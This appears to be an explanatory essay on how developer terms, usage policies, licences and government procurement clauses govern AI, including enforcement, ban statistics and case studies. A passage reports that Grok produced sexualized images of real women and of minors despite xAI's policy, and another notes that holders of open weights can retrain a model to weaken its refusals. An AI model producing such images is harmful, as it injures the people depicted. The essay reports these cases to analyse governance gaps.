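# Procurement contracts and terms of service as de facto AI governance

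## How can a contract govern AI?

Contracts set many of the working rules for artificial intelligence. A developer (a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others) sets conditions of use that everyone who signs up accepts. Customers also set conditions. A government agency that buys access to a model can write into the purchase contract how the developer must handle the agency's data, or which uses the developer must allow. No legislature votes on these conditions, but they amount to de facto governance when they determine what people do with AI or what developers build, whether or not a statute covers the same ground.

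### The contracts behind one chatbot

Fin is a customer-service chatbot that the software company Intercom sells to other businesses. Intercom uses models from several developers. Sher explains in *Intercom AI Products*, a guide for customers' lawyers, that one way it does this is by accessing Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a model-access service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). When a shopper on a shop's website asks Fin about a late parcel, this arrangement puts AWS, Intercom, and the shop between Anthropic and the shopper. Intercom is a deployer, meaning that it builds the model into its own product.

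A Bedrock customer such as Intercom makes two contracts at once. The first is with the cloud provider, AWS, and under its terms anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock also agrees to that company's terms (AWS 2026). The second is with the seller of the model. For Claude, the seller is Anthropic itself, whose commercial terms appear in full in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*; AWS only sends the invoice. A firm of Intercom's size may have negotiated its own version, but these terms apply by default.

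Anthropic's terms allow "Customer and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with Anthropic's Usage Policy, a separate document. The terms incorporate the policy by reference, which makes it part of the contract without reprinting it, so breaking the policy breaks the contract. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who uses Claude through a cloud platform must also follow the cloud provider's policies.

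Intercom then passes the rules on to its customers, who promise in its product terms (Intercom, 2026) not to use its AI products, or let others use them, in breach of Intercom's own acceptable use policy or the model providers' policies. Other software companies do the same. DataRobot's *AI Policy* binds users to a provider's terms "as though they were utilizing the product or service directly from such provider". Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) are little more than one sentence linking to the terms of AWS and the model makers. Because these references point to live web pages, a single edit by Anthropic can change the obligations of every business further down the chain, including some that have never dealt with Anthropic. Government contracting has a stricter version called the flow-down, which requires a contractor to put a given clause into its contracts with subcontractors.

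The chain can be longer. For its own AI support, the software company Knack (2026) lists Intercom's acceptable use policy alongside the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies, by its own wording, to "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", who are last in the chain. But the shopper with the late parcel has probably accepted only the shop's terms, if any, and may have read nothing.

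Anthropic addresses weak control over end users by holding the customer responsible. In its terms for Google's Vertex cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their end users complied. The current Anthropic *Commercial Terms of Service* set an unqualified rule for both customers and users, and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. Intercom also holds its customers responsible, so a shop that uses its chat window is responsible for whatever shoppers type into it.

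### The documents and what each one does

Companies use the names of these documents loosely. Here, "terms of service" means the standard contract that a user accepts to use a service, usually without negotiation. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person agrees simply by accessing Claude.

An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, such as designing weapons. The policy is not binding on its own. Developers make the restrictions binding by including them in terms of service or a licence, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey of 30 developers' policies.

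A licence is an owner's permission to use or copy something on stated conditions. Licences matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. For instance, the Technology Innovation Institute's licence for its Falcon 180B model forbids users from hosting the model behind their own programming interface.

Larger customers may negotiate the wording of an enterprise agreement. According to Sher, Intercom has this kind of arrangement with all of its model providers, under which they do not persistently store the prompts and answers that pass through Fin.

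An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages for a stated kind of claim. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of Amazon's own Nova models infringes someone else's intellectual property, and to pay any judgment.

A procurement clause is a term that a buyer, typically a public one, sets for what it purchases. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reports that in March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the US government's central purchasing, had draft guidance that would add "all lawful uses" language to procurement guidelines. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

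### Rules for users, rules for developers

Developers set rules for users through terms of service and acceptable use policies, while customers set rules for developers through procurement clauses and negotiated agreements. Which side sets the rules depends on who can more easily do without the deal. An individual has to accept the standard terms or go without the product, but a buyer large enough to matter to the seller's revenue can have the terms rewritten.

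A federal edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which the reseller Carahsoft offered to US agencies in 2025, shows how much a federal buyer can change. Anthropic can ordinarily revise its Usage Policy on 30 days' notice, but under the federal edition a revision would generally not take effect during a current order unless the agency bought more services. The Contract Disputes Act, the statute on claims under federal contracts, replaced the standard contract's private arbitration, and Anthropic had to keep performing during a dispute. Agencies did not have to indemnify Anthropic. Anthropic also warranted that the overall security of the service would not materially decrease during the order.

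The federal edition changed almost all the surrounding terms but kept the rules on use in the Usage Policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor those rules for certain government customers if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. When the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on use in 2026, the issue was whose judgment on that point should prevail.

Public buyers have considerable influence. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that over half of the AI tools in US federal agencies came from commercial vendors. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and Axios observed that its conditions for winning a contract can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. This is probably because a developer that has changed a product or a process for its largest customer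 may find it cheaper to keep the change for everyone. A contract can also govern AI by removing a developer's restrictions, as an "all lawful uses" clause does.

### Who can act on a breach

The Usage Policy forbids phishing emails, but if the shopper gets Fin to write one, Anthropic would struggle to sue the shopper for breach of contract. Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract are bound by it and can sue on it, and the shopper has made no contract with Anthropic. The ban on phishing exists to protect people like the email's recipient, but the recipient is party to none of the contracts and normally cannot enforce it. They would have to rely on other law, such as the law on fraud.

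The parties can write an exception to privity. An AWS clause on Microsoft software running on one of AWS's server products names Microsoft as an "intended third-party beneficiary" with the right to enforce the clause, although Microsoft does not sign it. Intercom's product terms, which pass on the rules of Anthropic and other developers, name no such beneficiary. Privity also limits what a deployer can change. If the developers' policies conflict with Intercom's *Acceptable Use Policy*, Intercom's policy prevails, but only between Intercom and its contracting parties. Anthropic has not agreed to this and can still hold Intercom to the original rule.

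Each company can therefore enforce the rules against its own customer: Anthropic against Intercom, Intercom against the shop, and the shop against the shopper. The quickest remedy is suspension, which doesn't require a court. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. But suspending Intercom would take Claude away from every other shop that uses Fin. This would harm both Anthropic and Intercom, so the threat is not very believable over one phishing email. The Usage Policy also allows milder steps, such as a warning or a cap on usage.

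Either side can terminate the contract for a material breach after giving the other 30 days' notice to fix it. Anthropic can also terminate without a breach on 30 days' notice, and the customer can leave at any time.

Damages for breach of contract play a small part. The standard terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A business that paid $50,000 in that period can recover at most $50,000, even if a breach by Anthropic cost it $500,000. The cap also limits what a customer can owe, which is one reason a developer will usually prefer suspending the customer to claiming damages. A damages claim would go to a single arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin, after 45 days of attempted settlement. Both sides can still ask for equitable relief, including an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.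 An injunction may be worth more than a year's fees to a customer whose confidential data a developer is misusing.

The cap does not cover indemnities, and this gives the chain much of its financial force. If the victim of the phishing email sued Anthropic, Anthropic's customer would have to defend the case and pay any judgment, without limit, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. Anthropic can thus recover money from its customer even where it has no right to sue the shopper directly. A deployer that has agreed to this has a reason to watch its own customers even if Anthropic never contacts it.

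### Private ordering and procurement as policy

Legal scholars use the term private ordering for rules that private parties make and enforce among themselves, by contract or custom, in place of state rules. Acceptable use policies fit this description well. Klyman treats them as a prominent effort at self-regulation and finds that governments have mostly been content to have them published. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but not to enforce them.

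A company can amend its own policy within weeks when a new kind of misuse appears, but private rules serve the rule-maker first. The contract that bars Anthropic's customers from using Claude to design weapons also bars them from using it to build a competing product. Klyman also warns that a company in a forbidden industry may negotiate a permissive private contract. Regulators and the public see only the published policy, so they would then misunderstand how people use the model.

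In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that an agency that buys a machine learning system often adopts a policy without noticing. Their leading example is COMPAS, a commercial program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would offend again. Eric Loomis challenged its use, and the case reached the state's supreme court. The courts were never able to establish how the program took gender into account, although the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question". Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated about using gender, and all the evidence suggested that it had left the choice to the vendor.

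They trace this to a "procurement mindset". Purchasing law is meant to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder has standing to challenge the result. Under administrative law, an agency that makes policy openly is expected to give reasons, draw on expertise and let the public take part, but those duties largely don't apply to purchases. They propose applying administrative law to the purchase of any system whose design settles a policy question.

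Their evidence comes from an earlier generation of software and concerns buyers who asked for too little. Others see an opportunity in the same facts. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes procurement as a possible "critical regulatory lever" that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. The two positions are compatible. An agency that starts to make demands of its vendors can no longer be accused of thoughtlessness, but it is still making policy through a process with little public participation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, has criticised the regulation of AI by contract.

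### A test for whether a contract governs

A contract governs to the extent that it changes someone's behavior, a breach can be detected, and someone able to act on the breach does so. These conditions help distinguish clauses that work from those that exist only on paper. Each is a matter of degree, and a clause can do well on one and badly on another.

The hardest requirement to meet in the first part is "because of it". Anthropic's policy forbids human trafficking, but so does criminal law, and a company that stays out of trafficking is not doing so because of the policy. A contract's effect is clearest where it forbids something the law permits or requires something the law does not. A rule may also work without enforcement. Klyman argues that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy despite gaps in policing. That is plausible but hard to measure, since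 a firm deterred by the policy looks the same as one that never considered the forbidden use.

How easily a company can detect a breach depends on the clause and on the company's place in the chain of contracts. Intercom requires its customers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and any visitor to the shop's website can check for the notice. A customer that secretly trains a rival model on Claude's answers is much harder to catch. On Bedrock, Anthropic normally has no access to what customers type or what Claude replies. AWS may run automated checks for breaches of a model provider's policy and share information about usage with the provider, but not the customer's content. The exception is what Anthropic calls "Covered Models", for which it may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even where it had promised a customer not to retain data.

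The third part depends on whether a party is willing to act as well as whether it can. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a customer has broken its terms to suspend them, but that customer is also a source of revenue. A shop that could block an abusive shopper may see no reason to spend staff time enforcing someone else's rules. Likewise, a public agency that has come to depend on a model may hesitate to terminate the contract over a broken promise, even when it clearly has the right to.

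## What do AI companies forbid their users to do?

Developers that publish an acceptable use policy largely agree on a core set of forbidden uses, including crime, harassment and disinformation. Statutes already forbid much of that core. The policies differ more on questions the law often leaves open, such as whether a political campaign may use a chatbot to write its leaflets.

### A baseline from 2024

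Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. For each developer, Klyman looked first in the terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, and then in any other document that the terms or licence made binding. Klyman drew the categories from the wording of the policies, not from a prepared list of harms. For example, lines about generating, promoting and distributing spam all counted as "spam". In a second pass, Klyman checked each policy against the full list of categories and marked one as present only if the wording was nearly identical. This produced a grid of 127 restrictions by 30 developers.

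All 30 policies forbid content that breaks the law. Disinformation or misinformation appears in 26 of them, as does harassment, while 21 mention child sexual abuse or other harm to children. Klyman infers from this gap that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. But a simpler explanation is that a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material, whereas disinformation is often lawful and has to be banned separately. Only nine policies mention political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons and seven surveillance.

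Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, followed by OpenAI and Cohere with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute had six. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 restrictions and other developers averaged 20, although open-weight developers have less power to enforce theirs. Klyman suggests that this weaker enforcement may partly explain their longer lists, since a developer loses little by adding a ban it cannot enforce. Many open-weight developers also reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions.

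These counts are a poor measure of strictness, because a policy with one broad ban on harming people scores one, while a policy that lists ten ways of harming people scores ten. Klyman's measure of similarity, the share of the 127 categories on which two policies have the same mark, has a related problem. Even if Anthropic's policy included all 15 of the restrictions listed by the start-up Reka, the two policies would match on only 57% of the categories.

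### Five uses in the policies of late 2026

Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. The current *SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four.

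| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids designing or operating weapons of any kind | Forbids developing, procuring or using weapons of any kind | No weapons clause, but bans on violence and illegal activity | Names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Surveillance | Forbids tracking without consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | Forbids real-time biometric identification in public and some profiling | Forbids tracking or monitoring without consent | Forbids stalking, doxing and invasions of privacy |
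| Elections | Forbids deception and voter suppression | Forbids campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Forbids deceptive claims about democratic processes | No election clause |
| Sexual content | Forbids all explicit content | Forbids sexual violence, non-consensual content and sexual content involving minors | Forbids explicit content, such as pornography | Forbids sexual images of real people and any sexualization of children |
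| High-stakes decisions | Requires qualified human review and disclosure; forbids use in criminal justice decisions | Requires human review | Requires human supervision if the decision harms someone's rights | Lists automated decisions as a forbidden use |

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed on weapons. Its ban covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the fitting of weapons to drones. Anthropic also states that it excludes no industry as such, so a missile manufacturer could use Claude for its payroll but not for guidance systems. xAI's policy doesn't mention artillery shells, for example, and has only a general ban on "critically harming" human life, which leaves far more room for argument about what a company that designs them may do.

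OpenAI's privacy rules forbid facial recognition databases built without consent, social scoring, and predicting crime solely from a person's traits or profile. These rules closely follow Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans similar practices, but they apply to OpenAI's customers everywhere, including in countries with no such law.

Meta has also drawn on Article 5 of the AI Act, though its rules vary by product and are harder to follow. In May 2026, *Somantix Ledger*, a newsletter that uses language models to help compare terms, reported that Meta had cut the list of prohibited activities in its global AI terms from 14 to eight. All six deleted items corresponded to prohibitions in Article 5. The next issue reported that Meta's global acceptable use policy contained six AI Act prohibitions, including those on social scoring and predictive policing, so the bans had apparently moved from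 one document to the other.

Meta publishes separate policies for its downloadable Llama models. The Llama 3 policy forbids military, warfare, espionage and weapons uses. Klyman found in 2024 that Meta's policy did not ban political campaigning, and that its limits on sexual content covered only prostitution and sexual violence. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and government agencies to write in if they want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose.

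The companies' policies differ most clearly on elections. OpenAI's policy, as worded, covers political campaigning itself, so a volunteer who asked for help with a candidate's fundraising letter would breach it. Anthropic and Google would allow the letter as long as it deceived nobody. xAI has no rule on elections, although its bans on impersonation and fake accounts would cover some of the same conduct.

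Anthropic's ban on sexual content extends to "erotic chats" between consenting adults. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses does not include consensual material for adults, and xAI's mainly covers sexual content involving real people and children. xAI's policy now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) recounts that users had prompted Grok to do this with photographs of women who had not consented.

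Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported in January that Grok had also published sexualized images of minors, although xAI's policy prohibited the sexualization of children. An acceptable use policy binds the user, but whether the model refuses a request depends on its training and on filters, which Klyman treats separately as the developer's "model behavior policy". A developer can therefore write a strict policy for users and still release a model that does what the policy forbids.

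Anthropic's rules on high-stakes decisions look the most like regulation. They cover eleven areas, from credit and hiring to asylum. A landlord who uses Claude to rank applicants for a flat must have the ranking reviewed by a qualified person with authority to change it, and must tell the applicants that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in the person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need human review. OpenAI also requires human review, but its policy has no general duty to tell the person affected. xAI's policy lists "making high-stakes automated decisions" as an example of breaking laws or regulations, so it is unclear whether a lawful automated decision breaches the policy.

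Chinese companies' policies reflect different concerns. Klyman found that DeepSeek and Baidu both forbade content "endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power". DeepSeek's 2024 terms also restricted some sexual content but did not mention weapons or election campaigning. The wording on state power comes from Chinese regulatory guidance, which specifies 31 risks that developers must prohibit. The EU asks developers to disclose whatever policy they have chosen, while China prescribes much of the content. A Chinese policy is therefore decided less independently by the company than an American one, even though both take the form of terms of service.

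### How the rules change

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited use for "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted the line, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier, as Klyman notes. In its changelog for January 10, 2024, OpenAI wrote only that the update made the policies "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that it had removed the ban.

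OpenAI's current policy forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI has thus replaced a ban with a system of permissions. It may grant exceptions to partners case by case, although its principles still rule out mass domestic surveillance. The policy does not list the partners or their terms.

Anthropic has also loosened its rules on political uses. Its September 2023 policy barred businesses from using Claude for "political campaigning or lobbying", which included "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections". In 2025 Anthropic replaced its blanket prohibitions on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The current policy, for example, forbids mass automated calls to voters that "conceal their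 artificial origin".

A longer policy is not always stricter. Anthropic's rule on weapons grew from one line to six between 2023 and 2026. Under the 2023 rule, users could not "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons. The current rule covers design and operation in much more detail, but on sales it prohibits only illegal ones and the evasion of controls. A licensed gun shop that wanted help with an advertisement would have breached the 2023 rule but probably would not breach the current one.

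Developers can make these changes without asking anyone because their terms let them revise the rules and treat continued use as agreement. Notice varies by company. OpenAI posted its latest changes 30 days before they took effect, and Anthropic emails customers when it updates its policy. Google's December 2024 rewrite took effect the day it was announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, though Google said it had only simplified the language and added exceptions.

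AI companies can change their terms within weeks. Meta issued terms for its Model API, the interface through which businesses call its models, on July 8, 2026, and a comparison by ConductAtlas shows that it had rewritten them by August 5. The July version made customers responsible for their use of the model's outputs, and the August version added responsibility for any actions the model takes on the customer's behalf. A business that objects to such a change can leave, but it may already have built a product on the model.

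### Rules about who the customer is

Some restrictions depend on the customer's location or ownership rather than on how it uses the model. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids users to give anyone access in breach of its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out where the company offers Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the regional restrictions to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could therefore lose access even if it had neither moved its office nor misused the model.

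Meta's licence for Llama 4 similarly grants no rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The copy of the policy in AboutCode's licence database contains an exception for end users of a product that incorporates the models. A firm based in Paris may not build its own product on Llama 4, but its employees may use an American product built on it.

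Some licences also restrict companies by size. Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, a company must request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Alibaba set a threshold of 100 million users for its Qwen-VL model. Such rules keep the models away from large competitors and have little to do with misuse.

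### One platform, several policies

Because Bedrock customers accept the model maker's policy as well as AWS's, AWS has to deal with a separate policy for each developer whose models it sells. In 2024 Klyman counted seven such developers, including Amazon, and found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of the categories. Some of that gap is due to the length of Anthropic's list, but the differences still cause practical difficulty, since a political consultant might be allowed to use one model on the platform but breach a contract by using another for the same work.

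A platform could build separate checks for each model or apply the strictest rule in every category to all of them. Separate checks are expensive, while applying the strictest rules would, for example, impose Anthropic's ban on erotic chats on people using models whose developers permit them. Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built systems to enforce each developer's policy, and less coordination between developers and platforms than the contracts rely on.

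Copies of these policies can also go out of date. Databricks, a data and AI platform, has hosted an October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. A customer who relied on it would miss the changes of November 2026. Under one of those changes, any platform or other service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models now needs OpenAI's prior approval, but a company that only builds a model into its own application does not.

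### Licences for models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models have no customer accounts to control, so they must put their rules in the licence. Meta's Llama 4 licence incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, under which anyone who uses the model agrees not to misuse it "or allow others to". Such licences can spread widely. According to research that Klyman cites, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used the licence for Llama 2.

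Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) serve the same purpose with a standard list of forbidden uses that any developer can adopt. The research collaborations BigScience and BigCode used them for the language model BLOOM and the coding model StarCoder 2. When Klyman wrote, nobody had tested the use restrictions in court, and few people were paid to enforce them. It is also unclear whether copyright, on which these licences rest, protects model weights.

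Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 set no limits on use. They let anyone run, change and sell the model, mainly on condition that copies keep the licence and copyright notices. Under the usual definition, only software without use restrictions counts as open source, so Llama does not qualify.

Several prominent developers have chosen permissive terms. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 that August. In August 2026 Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run locally, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. DeepSeek's restrictions depended on how a person got the model. Users of DeepSeek's own service had to accept its rules about state power, but the MIT licence on the downloaded R1 has no such rules.

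Meta was more cautious with a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training before release. This training matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer cannot add a filter or block a user later. But a user with the weights can retrain the model and weaken its refusals.

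A developer also cannot recall the weights. It can delete the file from its own page or publish later versions under a stricter licence, but copies already downloaded keep working. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on a desktop Mac. It can run there without sending Meta any data, so Meta sees no prompts and has no access to cut off. A developer's main remedy against an individual who ignores the licence is a lawsuit, but it would first have to find out who the person is.

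## How do companies detect and punish breaches?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts, limit what a user may do and close the account. But it can use those powers only against misuse it knows about, and some of the customers with the most sensitive uses have contracts that bar the developer from monitoring them.

### From a flagged message to a closed account

Enforcement starts when someone opens an account. Anthropic's listed reasons for banning people include signing up from an unsupported location and repeatedly breaching the Usage Policy. Identity checks matter again after a ban, because a banned user can try to return under another name.

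After a customer opens an account, software does most of the monitoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Automated classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether text breaks a rule, flagged suspect content, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things. A user who kept asking for forbidden content could get a warning, then a temporary suspension and, in severe cases, a ban. OpenAI also investigated unusual traffic from software connected to its models to learn about kinds of abuse that its classifiers did not yet cover.

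Known images of child sexual abuse are much easier to detect than fraud or stalking. Anthropic finds them by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of images already on record. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matches produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Companies cannot compile a similar list for fraud or stalking, because the same request may be innocent from one person and criminal from another.

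The last step, referral to the police, depends on a judgment about danger rather than about the contract. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken its policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and made no referral. Eight months later, DW reports, the user killed eight people, most of them at a local school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

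OpenAI had detected the breach and imposed the heaviest penalty its terms provide, but neither step addressed the danger. It later emerged that the shooter had a second account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI promised to tell the police about threats even if the user names no target or time. This lower threshold should catch more such cases, but will probably also send the police more conversations from people who intended no harm. Klyman warns of similar drawbacks earlier in enforcement, since close monitoring can invade users' privacy and stricter filters refuse more legitimate requests.

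Outside China, developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for breaches. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which Klyman also describes, require providers to respond to illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending their service.

### Investigations that start outside the company

Organised misuse needs a different approach because a scam network may run many accounts whose individual requests look harmless. OpenAI has investigators who trace such groups, and it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). These networks were involved in scams, covert influence campaigns, malicious cyber activity and efforts by authoritarian governments to control populations.

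OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas, some of them Chinese immigrants in the US, to encourage an influencer who criticised the country. The operators had ChatGPT write code to automate logins to several social media platforms. They also had it polish their internal work reports, and OpenAI learned from these reports how they tried to avoid being caught.

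Detecting breaches depends partly on companies passing information to one another, because each may hold only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement. OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. A developer can see a message that a scammer drafts, but usually not who receives it or whether the victim pays. A messaging service can see more of that activity. Some operators also divide their work between several developers' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, which leaves each developer with only part of the evidence.

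### What the ban figures leave out

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million listed in its January 2026 report for the second half of 2025. Its August 2025 report lists 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and its February 2025 report lists 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or someone may have created fake accounts in bulk. The scope of the count may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, but both 2026 reports also mention its terms of service and its Supported Regions Policy. Since Anthropic doesn't break down the total by rule, readers can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were used for something dangerous and how many were opened from unsupported countries.

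Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, nearly 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024 the rate was about 4%. If 11% of all bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But it may well be higher than 42,000, since some wrongly banned users never appeal and Anthropic may reject some good appeals.

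Undetected breaches are harder still to count. Anthropic publishes no estimate of them, and OpenAI's case studies, though detailed, can't be used to calculate a rate. More bans could therefore mean that Anthropic is catching a larger share of misuse or the same share of a larger total. A developer could estimate how much it misses by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations that no classifier had flagged. Reviewers would then be reading the private messages of people who aren't suspected of anything, which is a real objection, although a small sample might be enough for common kinds of misuse.

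The law has begun to require some of this reporting. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic must publish data on moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its Claude.ai website. This duty doesn't cover everything businesses build on Claude. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company combines its own detection systems with reports from users.

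### What the Transparency Index found

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compared developers' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed which companies they scored and made several indicators stricter.

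In the 2023 edition, 3 of 10 developers disclosed how they enforced their acceptable use policies, and only 2 gave users any reason when they enforced them. The 2025 edition has five indicators on these policies. Two cover who may use the model and for what, and every company met both. Two others cover how the company enforces the policy and how often. The fifth covers whether the rules differ by region.

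Wan and colleagues' scores imply that between six and 12 of the 13 companies disclosed something about enforcement, though they do not say how many met each enforcement indicator. Anthropic scored 100% on the five indicators, so it met both enforcement indicators. Meta scored 40%, which covers only the two indicators that every company met, so it met neither. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM and Writer scored 80%, so each met at least one. The remaining six companies, including OpenAI and xAI, scored 60%, and their one extra point may have been for regional differences rather than enforcement.

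That is probably better than three out of ten, but the questions differed between the two editions. The 2025 edition also dropped the indicators on whether users get reasons and can appeal, so it cannot show whether banned users are more likely to learn why they were banned.

OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it pointed the researchers to its step-by-step account of classifiers, reviewers and bans. In 2025 it cited a passage about its o3 model, which explained only that the model can refuse to use its image tool if a prompt may violate the policies. Unlike the earlier account, the passage didn't explain what happens to the user. OpenAI's threat reports fill part of the gap, but they are about organised groups and contain little about what gets an ordinary user banned.

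Participation in the index has fallen too. In 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Companies get points in the index for describing their enforcement, whether or not it works.

### When the developer cannot read the conversation

Enforcement depends on the developer being able to see what its customers do. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Intercom has a similar arrangement with its model providers. A classifier can still screen a request while the model is processing it, but reviewers have no conversation to read afterwards, and patterns that build up over several weeks are hard to notice.

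When a model runs on another company's cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, the developer depends on the cloud provider's checks. If the customer runs the software on its own servers, the supplier may see nothing. A classified government network adds another barrier, because the supplier's ordinary staff cannot access it and records of use do not normally leave it. Anthropic's limited ability to see how the military used its models became an issue in its dispute with the Pentagon.

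A supplier that cannot see the customer's content has to rely on billing records, what the customer tells it, and employees or journalists who learn of a breach some other way. Two sets of contracts with the Israeli government show how much then depends on how the contract is worded.

#### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

Microsoft sold Israel's Ministry of Defense software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its standard terms of service, acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct applied to the ministry as they do to any customer. They forbid uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilians.

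In May 2025, after employees and the public complained about the use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported on a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied.

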